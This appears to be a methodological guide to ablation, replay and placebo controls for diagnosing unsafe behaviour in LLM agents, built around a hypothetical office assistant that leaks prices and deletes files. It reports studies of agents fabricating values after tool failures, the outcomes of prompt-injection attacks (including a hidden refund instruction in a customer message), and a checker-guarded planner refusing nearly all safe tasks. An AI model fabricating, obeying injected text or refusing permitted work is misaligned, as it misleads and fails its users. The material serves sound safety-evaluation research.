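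It also matters whether the model can tell that something failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) gave the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Flash tool results that could not answer the question. It counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value that the result didn't support or gave a false reason for declining. No responses were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3 per cent were when it reported success and the value read "[REDACTED]". An investigator who blanks out the assistant's price file this way may find invented prices in its emails, and should not count them as leaks.

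A disabled tool can return a canned result instead of an error. For example, the email tool can record each message, reply "sent" and send nothing, which lets the investigator count attempted leaks without causing real ones. Doing this in every condition, including the full system, is sensible. However, the assistant may detect the simulation. If it "deletes" a file and then still sees it in the folder, it has evidence that no ordinary run would contain. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) criticises simulations with canned errors and write operations that do nothing, because they don't produce the faults that agents meet in practice. A better stand-in keeps track of its simulated actions, so that the deleted file disappears from the simulated folder.

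### Orchestrator

Deleting the orchestrator usually stops the system, because nothing else passes messages between the parts. The simplest substitute is routing by fixed rules. *ORCH* (2026) gives examples: send every mathematics question to agent A, use a stronger agent when the estimated difficulty exceeds a threshold, and call a checker if verification fails. The alternative is a direct call, which gives the whole task to a single language model.

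A direct call also changes the number of model calls, and this can distort the result. Jarmak points out that if one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of two independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². The same arithmetic applies to leaks. If each call has an independent 4 per cent chance of leaking something, then:

chance of a leak in three calls = 1 − (1 − 0.04)³ ≈ 11.5 per cent

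Replacing an orchestrator that makes three calls with a single call would cut the failure rate to 4 per cent, even if the orchestrator's coordination caused none of the failures. Real calls are not independent, so the numbers will differ, but the bias remains. Jarmak's solution is to add an intermediate condition that separates the effect of making fewer calls from the effect of arranging them differently. For the assistant, this could be three calls in a fixed order with no orchestrator.

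Fixed routing can keep the number of calls the same, but an orchestrator often does more than route. The orchestrator that Zhang and colleagues added to some of their agents also selected tools, checked the format of calls, enforced their order and limited what the agent could execute. The success rate was 41.9 per cent with it and 37.9 per cent in the minimal system, but the comparison can't show which of these jobs made the difference, if any did. The office assistant has the same problem. Leaks rose from 12 to 20 per cent when a bare substitute replaced its orchestrator, but the substitute neither routed steps nor checked them. The investigator should next disable only the check, and then only the routing. If leaks rise only when the check is disabled, the check was preventing them.

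*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) shows that routing can be studied separately. A language model declares one of four types of plan, and the system routes the plan to an executor built for that type. This routing closed much of the gap between what agents planned and what they did, although the models still often chose a poor type of plan.

### Deletion or replacement

Deleting a component removes its content, but it also puts the model in a situation it may rarely meet, such as a missing field or an instruction that refers to nothing. A replacement that looks normal changes only the content. *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?* (2026) makes this distinction for models that predict video. A wrong memory still has the structure the model was built to read, while zeros and random numbers don't. The substitute therefore has to accept and return the same kind of data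 as the original. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) enforce this in *AgentSpec* with fixed interfaces, which let them swap one memory for another without rewriting the rest of the agent.

Deletion can also hide a component's influence. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, gave customer-service agents a plan to look at record A first, a matching plan to look at record B first, or no plan. On 96 retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked at A first 90.9 per cent of the time with the A plan, 84.9 per cent with no plan and 0.3 per cent with the B plan. Deleting the A plan lowered that rate by only 6 points because the model usually looked at A first anyway. Replacing it with the B plan lowered the rate by almost 91 points, which shows that the model followed its plan closely.

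A model's default behaviour can depend on trivial details. In a further test on 20 retail tasks, Li and colleagues reversed the order of the records. Without a plan, Luna's choice of A fell from 96.7 per cent to zero, so the apparent effect of deleting the A plan rose from 3.3 points to 100. Swapping the plans had an effect of 100 points in either order.

An investigator could wrongly rule out the assistant's planner in the same way. Suppose the planner writes "include the latest prices" and the model would include them anyway. Deleting the plan would not change the leak rate, but changing it to "leave out prices" might stop the leaks, which would make the planner a good place for a repair.

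Replacement has weaknesses of its own. Every substitute has some content, and a different one may give a different answer, so it is worth trying more than one. If the presence of any notes at all makes the model overconfident, swapping one set for another will miss it. Deletion is also the right test when the owner really is thinking of running the assistant without a memory. Using both methods splits the memory's total effect into two parts:

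U(all) − U(no notes) = [U(all) − U(filler)] + [U(filler) − U(no notes)]

The first bracket is the effect of what the notes say, and the second is the effect of having notes at all. The assistant leaked in 12 per cent of runs with its memory and 3 per cent without it. If it leaks in 5 per cent of runs when harmless filler replaces the notes, then 7 of the 9 percentage points come from the content of the notes and 2 from their presence.

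The table lists the side effects most likely to pass for a loss of function, with a control for each.

| Component | Method | Side effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Return nothing | Shorter input, lost instructions | Keep the instructions and reply "no notes found"; add a filler condition |
| Memory | Return filler of equal length | Filler misleads the model or contains secrets | Harmless notes in the usual format; add a condition with no notes |
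| Memory | Make it read-only | Errors when the model tries to save | Confirm each note and discard it after the run |
| Planner | Delete the plan | Shorter input, lost reminders, a default that hides the plan's influence | Neutral text of equal length; a plan with different priorities |
| Planner | Use a fixed plan | New hints or warnings in the plan | An author who has only the planner's information and adds no warnings |
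| Planner | Run it on another model | Extra turn compared with having no plan | A plan from the original model, delivered in the same number of turns |
| Tool | Hide it from the list | Model uses another route or calls the missing tool | Log substitutes and failed calls |
| Tool | Return an error | Model reacts to the error | The same error from a harmless tool |
| Tool | Return a canned result | Later results contradict it | A simulated tool that tracks its own state |
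| Orchestrator | Use fixed routing | Lost checks as well as lost routing | Disable the checks and the routing separately |
| Orchestrator | Call one model directly | Fewer model calls | The same number of calls in a fixed order |

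## Scoring, replay, sham controls and the number of runs

An ablation compares how often the full and ablated systems produce an unsafe outcome, so the investigator has to define that outcome before the first run. "Leaks confidential details" is too vague for the office assistant. An email that mentions "a keener offer from another firm" might or might not count, and an investigator who already suspects the memory may judge the full system more strictly than the ablated one. A usable definition is that an email to an outside address contains one of forty planted details, such as a price of £4,317 that appears nowhere else. For deletions, the unsafe outcome could be that a file not covered by the user's request is missing after the run.

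A program can check both definitions and will always return the same result for the same record. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, prefers such rules to a language model's verdicts, which add noise. The checking program also needs to be tested. Canale and Soulis scored agents in a simulated retailer's back office by comparing the final records with the required ones, and refunds had to match to the cent. Before paying for any runs, they confirmed on 720 tasks that a perfect solver always passed and that an agent that did nothing always failed.

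Some leaks take judgement to detect, because the assistant may paraphrase a price as "a little over four thousand". If a language model judges these cases, it should not know which version of the system wrote the email, and a person should check a sample of its verdicts. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, checked 72 verdicts from their judge and confirmed five errors, all in the same direction. A judge that misses the same share of leaks in both conditions only makes the effect look smaller. It is worse if the judge misses more of the ablated system's leaks because that system words its emails differently, since this would create an apparent effect where there is none. Changing the scoring rule alone has reversed some findings about scaffolds.

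### Safety through incapacity

An agent that does nothing would fail every task but leak nothing, so the unsafe rate is hard to interpret without the task success rate. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a measured example. In its system, VIRF, a language model plans household tasks in a simulated kitchen, and a logic program checks each plan against safety rules, such as not running a microwave with metal inside. If a plan breaks a rule, the program reports which facts make it dangerous and the model tries again. In an ablation called VIRF-Reject, the program reported only that the plan was invalid.

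Neither version produced a hazardous plan on the 210 test tasks, so the explanations made no difference to the unsafe rate. They did affect how many tasks succeeded. The full system met its goals in 77.3 per cent of tasks and VIRF-Reject in only 63.4 per cent, while wrongful refusals of safe tasks rose from 20.2 to 33.0 per cent. Refusals rose nearly as much as success fell, so the model probably gave up on most of the tasks it no longer completed.

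VIRF-Reject was still useful, but a weaker planner made the system useless, even though the hazard rates alone would suggest that the checker had solved the problem. With the small model Qwen-7B, the full system produced no hazardous plans, but it refused 97.9 per cent of the safe tasks and met its goals in none. When the same model planned in one attempt without the checker, it produced hazardous plans 46 per cent of the time and met its goals in 7 per cent of tasks.

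It may seem fairer to compare the unsafe rates of completed tasks only. This introduces a bias, because removing a component also changes which tasks the system completes. Suppose half of the assistant's tasks are easy and leak in 4 per cent of runs, and half are hard and leak in 20 per cent, which gives 12 per cent overall. Suppose also that removing the planner has no effect on leaks but leaves 40 of every 50 hard tasks unfinished. In 100 runs, the assistant then completes 50 easy tasks with 2 leaks and 10 hard tasks with 2 leaks:

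leak rate among completed tasks = (2 + 2) / (50 + 10) ≈ 6.7 per cent

The other 8 leaks happened in unfinished runs, which this count excludes, so the planner appears to cause almost half of the leaks although it causes none. Dividing by the number of runs started avoids this error.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found a similar bias in ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs, most of which contain an attack. They compared attacks in responses from online services with attacks through local sources (files, stored memories and tool descriptions). By their counts, 57.9 per cent of service attacks and 56.5 per cent of local attacks led to an unsafe action. Among runs where they could find the attack text in the transcript, however, the rate was higher for local attacks, at 65.8 per cent against 58.5 per cent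 for service attacks. They found the text in 96.65 per cent of the service runs but only 69.31 per cent of the local runs, so the second comparison left out a much larger share of the local runs.

Counting unsafe actions without a denominator would have been even more misleading. Service responses carried 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6 per cent of the tasks, so the first figure alone is not evidence of a weakness in agents. After adjusting for the kind of attack and the kind of behaviour, Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimated an odds ratio of 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data do not show a difference in either direction. Before looking at outcomes, they had decided to abandon the comparison if they could find the attack text in fewer than 70 per cent of either group's runs. The local group fell short by 17 runs, so they declared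 the measurement unusable.

### Replaying a run up to a chosen step

To test what caused a single leak, an investigator can return to that run and change one thing in it. Luan and colleagues built a tool for this, SymTrace, which works as follows:

1. During the original run, SymTrace copies every request to a model or tool, along with the result and its place in the order of events.
2. For the replay, it restarts the system with the same task, starting state and settings.
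3. Whenever the system makes a model or tool call, SymTrace compares the request with the recorded one. If they match, it returns the recorded result without making the call. If they differ, the replay stops.
4. At the chosen step, it applies the change under test. From then on, every call goes to the real model and tools.

In the assistant's leak, the memory returned the rival's price at step 3. The investigator can replay the first two steps, make the memory return "no notes found" at step 3, and see whether the assistant still emails the price when run live from there. Replayed tool calls have no effect on the outside world, so the investigator must also restore any files that the original run had changed by that point.

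Luan and colleagues collected 536 failures by running 200 web tasks on three agent frameworks. Restarting the task from the beginning reproduced the recorded failure in 67.97 per cent of attempts, and replaying up to the faulty step reproduced it in 80.78 per cent. Restarting reproduced 41.42 per cent of the failures in all three attempts, and replaying reproduced 52.43 per cent. The model ran at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove most of the randomness from its output, so a plain rerun is a poor way to reproduce a failure even under favourable conditions.

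Replay did not reach 100 per cent because everything from the faulty step onwards ran live. In one case, three replays with identical beginnings ended in three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia's server had answered the original request but rejected the replayed one because it had received too many requests. In 71 per cent of cases, replay reused only two or three recorded events. Its advantage over a rerun was about 10 percentage points in those cases and about 26 points when it reused nine or more events, so replay should help most with long runs.

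### Checking that the restored run is the same run

A quicker method is to save a snapshot of the system partway through a run and restore it later. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in an environment where tools fail at random, with a fixed program in place of the language model. They restored snapshots at 24 points and compared each continuation with the original run. The restored snapshots matched the saved ones byte for byte, but the continuation differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when they failed 20 per cent of the time.

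The saved state was missing the position of the random-number generator. The generator produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value, or seed, and the environment used these numbers to decide which tool calls failed. The original run was partway through the sequence, but each restored copy started again from the beginning. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, all 24 continuations matched. Rebuilding the state by repeating the recorded steps from the start with the same seed worked equally well.

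Two common checks would have missed the fault. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 cases, because they all restarted from the same wrong place. The final grade never changed, because the program kept retrying until its calls succeeded. Only an event-by-event comparison with the original run revealed the difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences change what a language model does, but an agent that sees a tool fail may well act differently.

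How faithful a replay looks also depends on what the investigator compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) repeated the recorded actions of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before every action raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were trivial differences in text, such as the expiry of a login token, but in four cases the database contents differed even though the printed output and test results matched. An investigator studying leaks should therefore compare the emails and stored notes, since these can differ even when the task grades match.

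The language model is usually the part of a run that cannot be replayed exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent the same requests to a hosted model again with the same seed, and none of four comparable pairs of answers matched. A model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34 answers. The sample is small, but Shah gives a general reason to expect hosted models to vary. Hosted services process many users' requests together, and the grouping slightly changes the arithmetic. An investigator who uses a hosted model can still restore the same starting point, but has to continue from it many times and compare how often each outcome occurs.

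### Changing the history and continuing

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a standard of evidence based on restored states. On their view, a claim that an agent failed because of something in its history needs support from an executed counterfactual. The investigator restores the system to a point before the failure, changes only the part of the history that the claim blames, lets the same agent continue, and compares the outcome with a continuation from the unchanged history. They describe four kinds of change:

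- Healed history corrects the earlier errors in the text. The assistant's record would show a draft without the rival's price.
- A provenance swap keeps the text identical but attributes it to another source. The note with the price would appear as a message from the user.
- Placebo history replaces the text with inert or idealised material of the same length and number of turns.
- Counterfactual injection adds an error, an outdated value or a summary that was not there before. A confidential price could go into the record of a run that did not leak.

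Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite earlier experiments of each kind, some with large effects. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), moving an identically worded wrong claim from the model's own reasoning to a user, tool or memory message raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), replacing most of an 80-round game history with invented cooperative rounds raised one model's cooperation from 6.9 to 97.4 per cent.

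These changes are finer than an ablation, since healing one retrieved note tests that note rather than the whole memory. Unlike the text-deletion scores used on finished traces, they let the agent act again after the change. Their main limitation is that they change what the agent reads but not what has happened. If the assistant has deleted a file, a corrected history that says the file is safe won't match the folder's contents, so the investigator has to go back to before the deletion or restore the file as well.

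The proposed standard is stricter than current practice. Neither of the proposal's own measurements, the ActBench count and the snapshot test, applies it, and a larger experiment with eight versions of the history has been designed but not run. The argument for the standard is that errors can occur without it, which both measurements demonstrate.

### Sham controls and the luck of a second try

If the investigator replays the leak with the memory switched off and the assistant no longer emails the price, the assistant might also have behaved safely on a second try with the memory on. Luan and colleagues repeated each of 54 successful runs three times with the same settings. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. When outcomes change this often without any intervention, one changed outcome is very weak evidence that the intervention caused the change.

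The same study measured how often retrying a failed task produces a success. Restarting the task up to three times did so for 6.90 per cent of the 536 failures. Asking the system to reflect on its mistakes, or adding a separate critic, did worse, at 4.29 and 3.73 per cent over three attempts. Some of these successes were accidental. In one task, the system had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. It never found the weather records, but in one rerun it guessed 30 per cent from general knowledge and the grader accepted the answer.

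Rules and a language model judge together picked a suspicious step, and SymTrace replayed the run up to that step and added an instruction suited to the type of error. This single edit repaired 20.15 per cent of failures. As controls, Luan and colleagues tried a single edit at a random step, which repaired 3.73 per cent, and a single edit at the last step, which repaired 1.31 per cent. The extra attempt therefore can't explain the gain. The gain could still come from the choice of step, the more specific instruction, or both, because the control edits used neither the suspicious step nor the diagnosis of the error.

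A sham control gives a direct measure of what the handling does by itself. It takes the system through the same procedure as the ablation but leaves the component working, much as a surgeon might operate on an animal without making the lesion. For the assistant's memory, the sham run uses the same restart and the same software for intercepting notes, but the software passes the notes on. The effect measure becomes:

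effect of memory = U(sham) − U(notes withheld)

If the untouched assistant leaks in 12 per cent of runs, the sham version in 11 per cent and the version without notes in 3 per cent, removing the notes accounts for 8 percentage points of the drop and the handling for 1.

Canale and Soulis built such a control into ReplayRCA. A language model reads a failed run, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. The benchmark restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue, five times in all. It then does the same with the agent's own original action, which serves as the placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

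causal repair = success with the new action − success with the original action

Runs that repeated the original action at a random step succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time. After subtracting the placebo, these random repeats scored −0.6 points, close to the zero expected of a change that does nothing. The best model, Grok 4.7, succeeded 55.8 per cent of the time before the subtraction and scored +51.3 points after it.

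The placebo has to be applied at the same step as the repair, because the chance of recovery varies along a run. In one refund task, the agent recovered in three of five placebo continuations from step 42 but in one of five from step 43. Gemini 3.8 Flash's repair proposed a different refund at step 42, and all five continuations failed. Without the placebo, the repair would have seemed to have no effect. The comparison suggests that it did harm, but five continuations are too few to be sure.

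A high score does not necessarily show where the fault began. Canale and Soulis point out that if an agent skips the policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, the failure can be repaired at either step.

Other studies edit and resume runs without this control, which makes their results harder to interpret. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split each failed run into attempts at the task, guessed what went wrong in each, edited the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point, and resumed the run three times. The resumed runs succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time on two sets of harder web tasks, 27.5 per cent on an easier set and 49.0 per cent on mathematics problems. The mathematics result is the least convincing, because the system had solved 91 per cent of the problems at the first attempt and might have solved many of the rest on a second try. Two self-correction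 methods recovered none of 26 failures on one of the harder sets, but neither resumed the run from the same step without an edit. The results are also harder to interpret because the model that wrote the edits could see the correct answer.

DoVer does deal well with another problem, agents that may not carry out the edit. Ma and colleagues counted a guess as validated if at least two of the three runs succeeded, and refuted if the agents followed the edit but made little or no progress. In one refuted case, the edit told the web-browsing agent to open a file it had already opened. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive, often because the agents could not do what the edit asked. One edit told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but it had no tool for that. The inconclusive share was 66.7 and 57.6 per cent on the harder sets and 28.6 per cent on the easier one. Counting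 these cases as refuted would have ruled out many guesses without testing them.

Shah uses the second try to locate the cause. *Causal Agent Replay* keeps a run's actions up to a chosen step, has the same model decide again at that step, and continues the run from there. It repeats this many times to estimate how often the outcome is bad. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. A new decision about the refund can prevent the harm, but a new decision about the confirmation comes too late because the money has already been sent.

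Deciding again at an early, irrelevant step also seems to help, because the model then decides everything afterwards again, including the refund. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a new decision still makes a measurable difference, meaning that the confidence interval for its effect excludes zero. This rule depends on the number of continuations. With only a few, the interval for a late step may include zero even though its effect is real, and the blame then moves to an earlier step. So far, Shah has tested the method only on small artificial models with known causes, where it found the right step. (A second method in the paper divides blame between steps that cause harm only together.)

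### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends mostly on how common the unsafe outcome is and how much the removal changes it. Researchers usually plan for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the rates with and without the component are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of runs in each condition is approximately:

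n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5 per cent limit on false alarms, and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For a fall from 30 to 20 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290 runs in each condition. The table applies the formula to other changes, including two from the assistant.

| Change in the unsafe rate | Runs in each condition |
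|---|---|
| 60% to 30% | about 40 |
| 12% to 3% (assistant without its memory) | about 130 |
| 30% to 20% | about 290 |
| 12% to 20% (assistant with a bare substitute for its orchestrator) | about 325 |
| 2% to 1% | about 2,300 |

Detecting that an ablation has halved a rare harm takes far more runs than detecting the same reduction in a common one, so a test set in which the assistant leaks in 2 per cent of runs needs many runs to identify causes. Using tasks that make a leak more likely reduces the number needed. So does replaying recorded leaks from just before the decisive step, if the leak recurs in most continuations. But an effect measured in either way applies to those tasks or incidents, and its size in ordinary use may be very different.

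Zero leaks in 100 runs are compatible with a true leak rate of nearly 3 per cent. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no leaks in 100 runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 per cent. After *n* runs without a failure, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. VIRF's zero hazardous plans in 210 tasks are compatible with a rate of up to about 1.4 per cent, or more if the refused tasks do not count as plans. Showing that a rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

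The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated runs of one task are not. If *m* runs share each task and their outcomes have a correlation of *ρ*, the useful number of runs is roughly:

useful runs = total runs / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

With 29 tasks, 10 runs of each and a correlation of 0.2 between runs of the same task, the 290 runs provide about as much information as 104 independent runs. Adding tasks therefore helps more than adding repeats. Using the same tasks in both conditions recovers some of the lost precision, because differences in task difficulty then affect both rates. It is easy to overestimate an experiment's sensitivity. Pakhomov and Nijkamp first wrote that their planned experiment could detect effects of 4 to 5 percentage points, then found that the formula gave 8 to 10.

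Testing several components raises the risk of a false positive. Three components and two unsafe outcomes make six comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and no component has any effect, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. Standard corrections reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison, which takes more runs, and detecting interactions takes even more. Canale and Soulis compared 13 models on 62 failures, and after such a correction none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant, even though the scores ranged from +32.3 to +51.3. They estimate that separating two models 10 points apart would take about 84 failures.

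## Single and double dissociations: what they show

When leaks fall after a component is removed, the component may have contributed to leaks in particular, or its removal may have weakened the assistant in general and reduced leaks first. The leak rate alone can't show which happened, but measuring a second behaviour in the same runs often can. In a single dissociation, a removal changes one behaviour and leaves another unchanged. In a double dissociation, one removal changes behaviour X but not Y, and a second removal changes Y but not X.

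The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. Davies's *Double Dissociation* describes the problem that led to it. Damage to the temporal lobes impairs visual discrimination but can leave discrimination by touch intact, which suggests that these lobes serve vision and not touch. Teuber objected that visual discrimination might just be more vulnerable to damage. Karl Lashley had already described a similar pattern in rats. Destroying more than 15 per cent of the cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed a rat's habit of running a complex maze, while the habit of running a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as 50 per cent. This difference does not show that a specific region of the cortex handles complex mazes.

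Teuber's remedy was to look for a second patient with damage in a different place and the reverse pattern. The best-known pair is HM and KF, whose cases involve memory. After surgeons removed part of the temporal lobes on both sides of his brain, HM could still repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. HM's case alone could mean that long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs and something more, as the leading theory of the 1960s held. But KF, who had suffered a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits and still learned new material normally. The psychologist Tim Shallice called this "theoretically impossible" when he first heard about KF from a colleague. Together, the two cases shifted support towards theories with a second route into long-term memory.

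### Two removals and two behaviours

Suppose an investigator tests the office assistant on tasks chosen to provoke both of its faults, with 300 runs in each condition. The figures are again invented.

| Condition | Runs with a leak | Runs with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 30% | 30% |
| Without memory | 4% | 29% |
| Without planner | 28% | 5% |

Removing the memory seems to stop most leaks and leave deletions alone, and removing the planner seems to do the reverse. These claims are not all equally secure. For *n* independent runs in each condition, a 95 per cent interval extends this far on either side of the measured difference:

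margin of error = 1.96 × √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*)

For the memory's effect on leaks, this gives a margin of 5.6 points either side of the 26-point fall. For its effect on deletions, the margin is 7.3 points either side of a 1-point fall, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 6, even though the cell looks unchanged.

To claim that a removal has no effect, the investigator must set an equivalence margin before the runs, which is the largest change that would be too small to matter. The usual test then requires the whole 90 per cent interval to lie within that margin. Here the intervals run from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 5 for the memory's effect on deletions, and from a fall of 8 to a rise of 4 for the planner's effect on leaks. Both results pass with a margin of 10 points and fail with a margin of 5. A firm that would mind one extra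 lost file in every twenty tasks can't use the 10-point margin. With a margin of 5 points, it would take about 1,440 runs in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of passing, even if the removals truly have no effect.

Comparing the two ablated systems with each other avoids this difficulty. The assistant's leak rate is 24 points lower without its memory than without its planner, and its file-deletion rate is 24 points higher. Each difference is accurate to about 6 points, which is enough to establish that they have opposite signs, even though neither claim of "no effect" is very precise.

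### What a crossing rules out

Shallice called a dissociation a "resource artefact" if it arises because two tasks make different demands on the same system. For example, damage to a single system could explain why a patient can read common words but not rare ones, because rare words are harder. In the 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, Shallice showed that some apparent double dissociations have the same explanation.

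Two removals that differ only in how much they reduce an assistant's initiative can look like a double dissociation. Suppose removal A reduces initiative slightly, cutting deletions from 30 to 10 per cent and leaving leaks at 28 per cent. Removal B reduces it much more, cutting deletions from 30 to 8 per cent and leaks from 28 to 2 per cent. A mainly affects deletions and B affects leaks more, but B lowers both rates further than A does, as a larger dose of the same treatment would. The pattern arises because deletions fall with a small loss of initiative, while leaks fall only with a large one.

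The pattern in the table is different because each removal gives the lower rate of one behaviour. If leaks and deletions both fall as initiative falls, the leak rates imply that the assistant has less initiative without its memory than without its planner. The deletion rates imply the opposite, so no single scale of this kind can produce both results.

This argument assumes that both rates move in the same direction along the scale, which may be false for unsafe behaviours. An assistant limited to a certain number of actions might delete more files whenever it sends fewer emails. Changing the share of its effort that goes into email would then move the two rates in opposite directions, and two removals that changed this share differently would produce a crossing.

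Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, made the general objection that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations. They proposed a stronger test, the reversed association, and came back to the subject with *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). A reversed association has two parts:

- Between one pair of conditions, both behaviours change in the same direction.
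- Between another pair, which may share a condition with the first, they change in opposite directions.

The two ablated assistants supply the second part. For the first part, the investigator could compare the full system with a version that runs on a more cautious language model. If the cautious version leaks in 15 per cent of runs and deletes files in 15 per cent, both rates have fallen. (The full system and the version without a planner also differ in the same direction on both behaviours, but the 2-point gap in leaks is well within the margin of error.) If both rates depended on a single process, and each either always rose or always fell as that process strengthened, they could not move in the same direction in one comparison and in opposite directions in another.

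Kadlec and van Rooij worked out how much this proves in *Beyond Existence*, a reply to the 2003 paper. An ordinary crossing is enough to reject a single process if every relationship runs in the same direction, but if the direction may differ between behaviours, the investigator needs the reversed association. Even then, the two processes need not be independent. In their example, performance on a task is *p*₁ + *p*₂, and the second process depends entirely on the first, with *p*₂ = −*p*₁². Performance is then *p*₁ − *p*₁², which rises until *p*₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls, and this can produce a reversed association. Similarly, the assistant's planner could be a separate process whose every decision follows from what the memory returned.

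### A crossing in a robot agent

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTER*, built a robot agent that learns from experience how to use its tools, and tested it in simulated kitchens. They removed one group of tools at a time and ran five trials of each of ten tasks. The full system succeeded in 92 per cent of trials. Success fell to 50 per cent without the perception tools, 40 per cent without the planning tools and 28 per cent without the action model, a neural network that turns images and instructions into movements. The robot kept its basic controls throughout, so it could still move without the action model.

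On two of the tasks, the order of the last two removals reversed:

| Task | Successes without planning tools | Successes without the action model |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting bottles for recycling | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Stirring vegetables | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The bottle result is fairly strong for so few trials, since a split this uneven would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time. The vegetable result depends on one successful trial, without which there would be no crossing. The two tasks also stand out among the ten because of their results, which makes a chance reversal more likely. Every removal lowered success on all ten tasks, so neither removal left either task unaffected.

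Removing the action model did the most damage on average, but on the bottle-sorting task, removing the planning tools did much more. An investigator who ranks components by their average effect over many tasks may therefore blame the wrong one for a particular failure. The bottle task alone supports this conclusion, although the data do not establish a double dissociation.

### Crossings without separate modules

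A reliable double dissociation shows that two removals have different effects. Many neuropsychologists have gone further and inferred that the brain has a separate module for each task. Plaut (1995) challenged this inference in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* with an artificial neural network that read words aloud by way of their meanings. The network used the same two sets of connections for concrete words, such as "bed", and abstract words, such as "loss". One set produced a first approximation of a word's meaning, and the other, which looped back on itself, refined it.

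Davies reports that removing 20 per cent of the first set of connections severely impaired the reading of abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70 per cent of the second set, the looping connections, impaired the reading of concrete words more than abstract ones. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the looping connections and depended less on the first set. A neuropsychologist who saw only the reading scores might have concluded that the network had a separate module for each kind of word.

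In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria regards the disagreement with Plaut as mostly one of terminology. Bullinaria and Nick Chater had earlier found that damage to fully distributed networks produced only single dissociations, once they had excluded artefacts of very small networks. Plaut's network was not fully distributed in this sense, because its two sets of connections did different jobs. On this reading, the double dissociation correctly revealed two parts, but naming them after the words they affected would be a mistake. Likewise, the table gives no reason to call the assistant's memory "the leaking module", since its job is to supply notes.

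Chance can also produce a double dissociation. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, trained ten copies of a simpler network, made ten duplicates of each and removed randomly chosen connections. Damage to the connections between spelling and meaning usually harmed performance on abstract words more, but at every level of damage, from 10 to 80 per cent, some networks did worse on concrete words. Two networks with the same amount of damage to the same set of connections could therefore form a double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett had made a similar point in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, where the apparent dissociations were just the tails of a bell curve.

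A double dissociation can appear in a system that has no separate modules. Davies quotes an example of Shallice's, in which one patient has a blind spot at 9 degrees from the centre of vision and another has one at 15 degrees. Each can see where the other can't, but they have lost different patches of the same continuous map. The assistant's memory has no separate modules either. Deleting one client's notes in one test and another client's in a second would produce a perfect double dissociation between leaks about the two clients, even though both sets of notes belong to the same store.

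### Effects beyond the removed part

Inferences from damage usually assume that the remaining parts work as before. The cognitive neuropsychologist Max Coltheart calls this subtractivity: damage can remove components but can't add new ones. The psychologist Martha Farah criticized a similar assumption, that damage has only local effects, and replied to critics in *Interactions on the interactive brain* (1994). If brain regions constantly influence one another, damage to one changes how the others behave. A patient's symptoms may then reflect how healthy regions respond to abnormal signals rather than what the damaged region normally does.

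In an agent system, the assumption holds for the remaining components' weights and prompts, but not for their inputs. With the assistant's memory removed, the planner would respond to any given input as it did before, but its inputs no longer contain notes. If the planner therefore writes more cautious plans, and these prevent some leaks, then part of the 26-point fall in leaks came through the planner.

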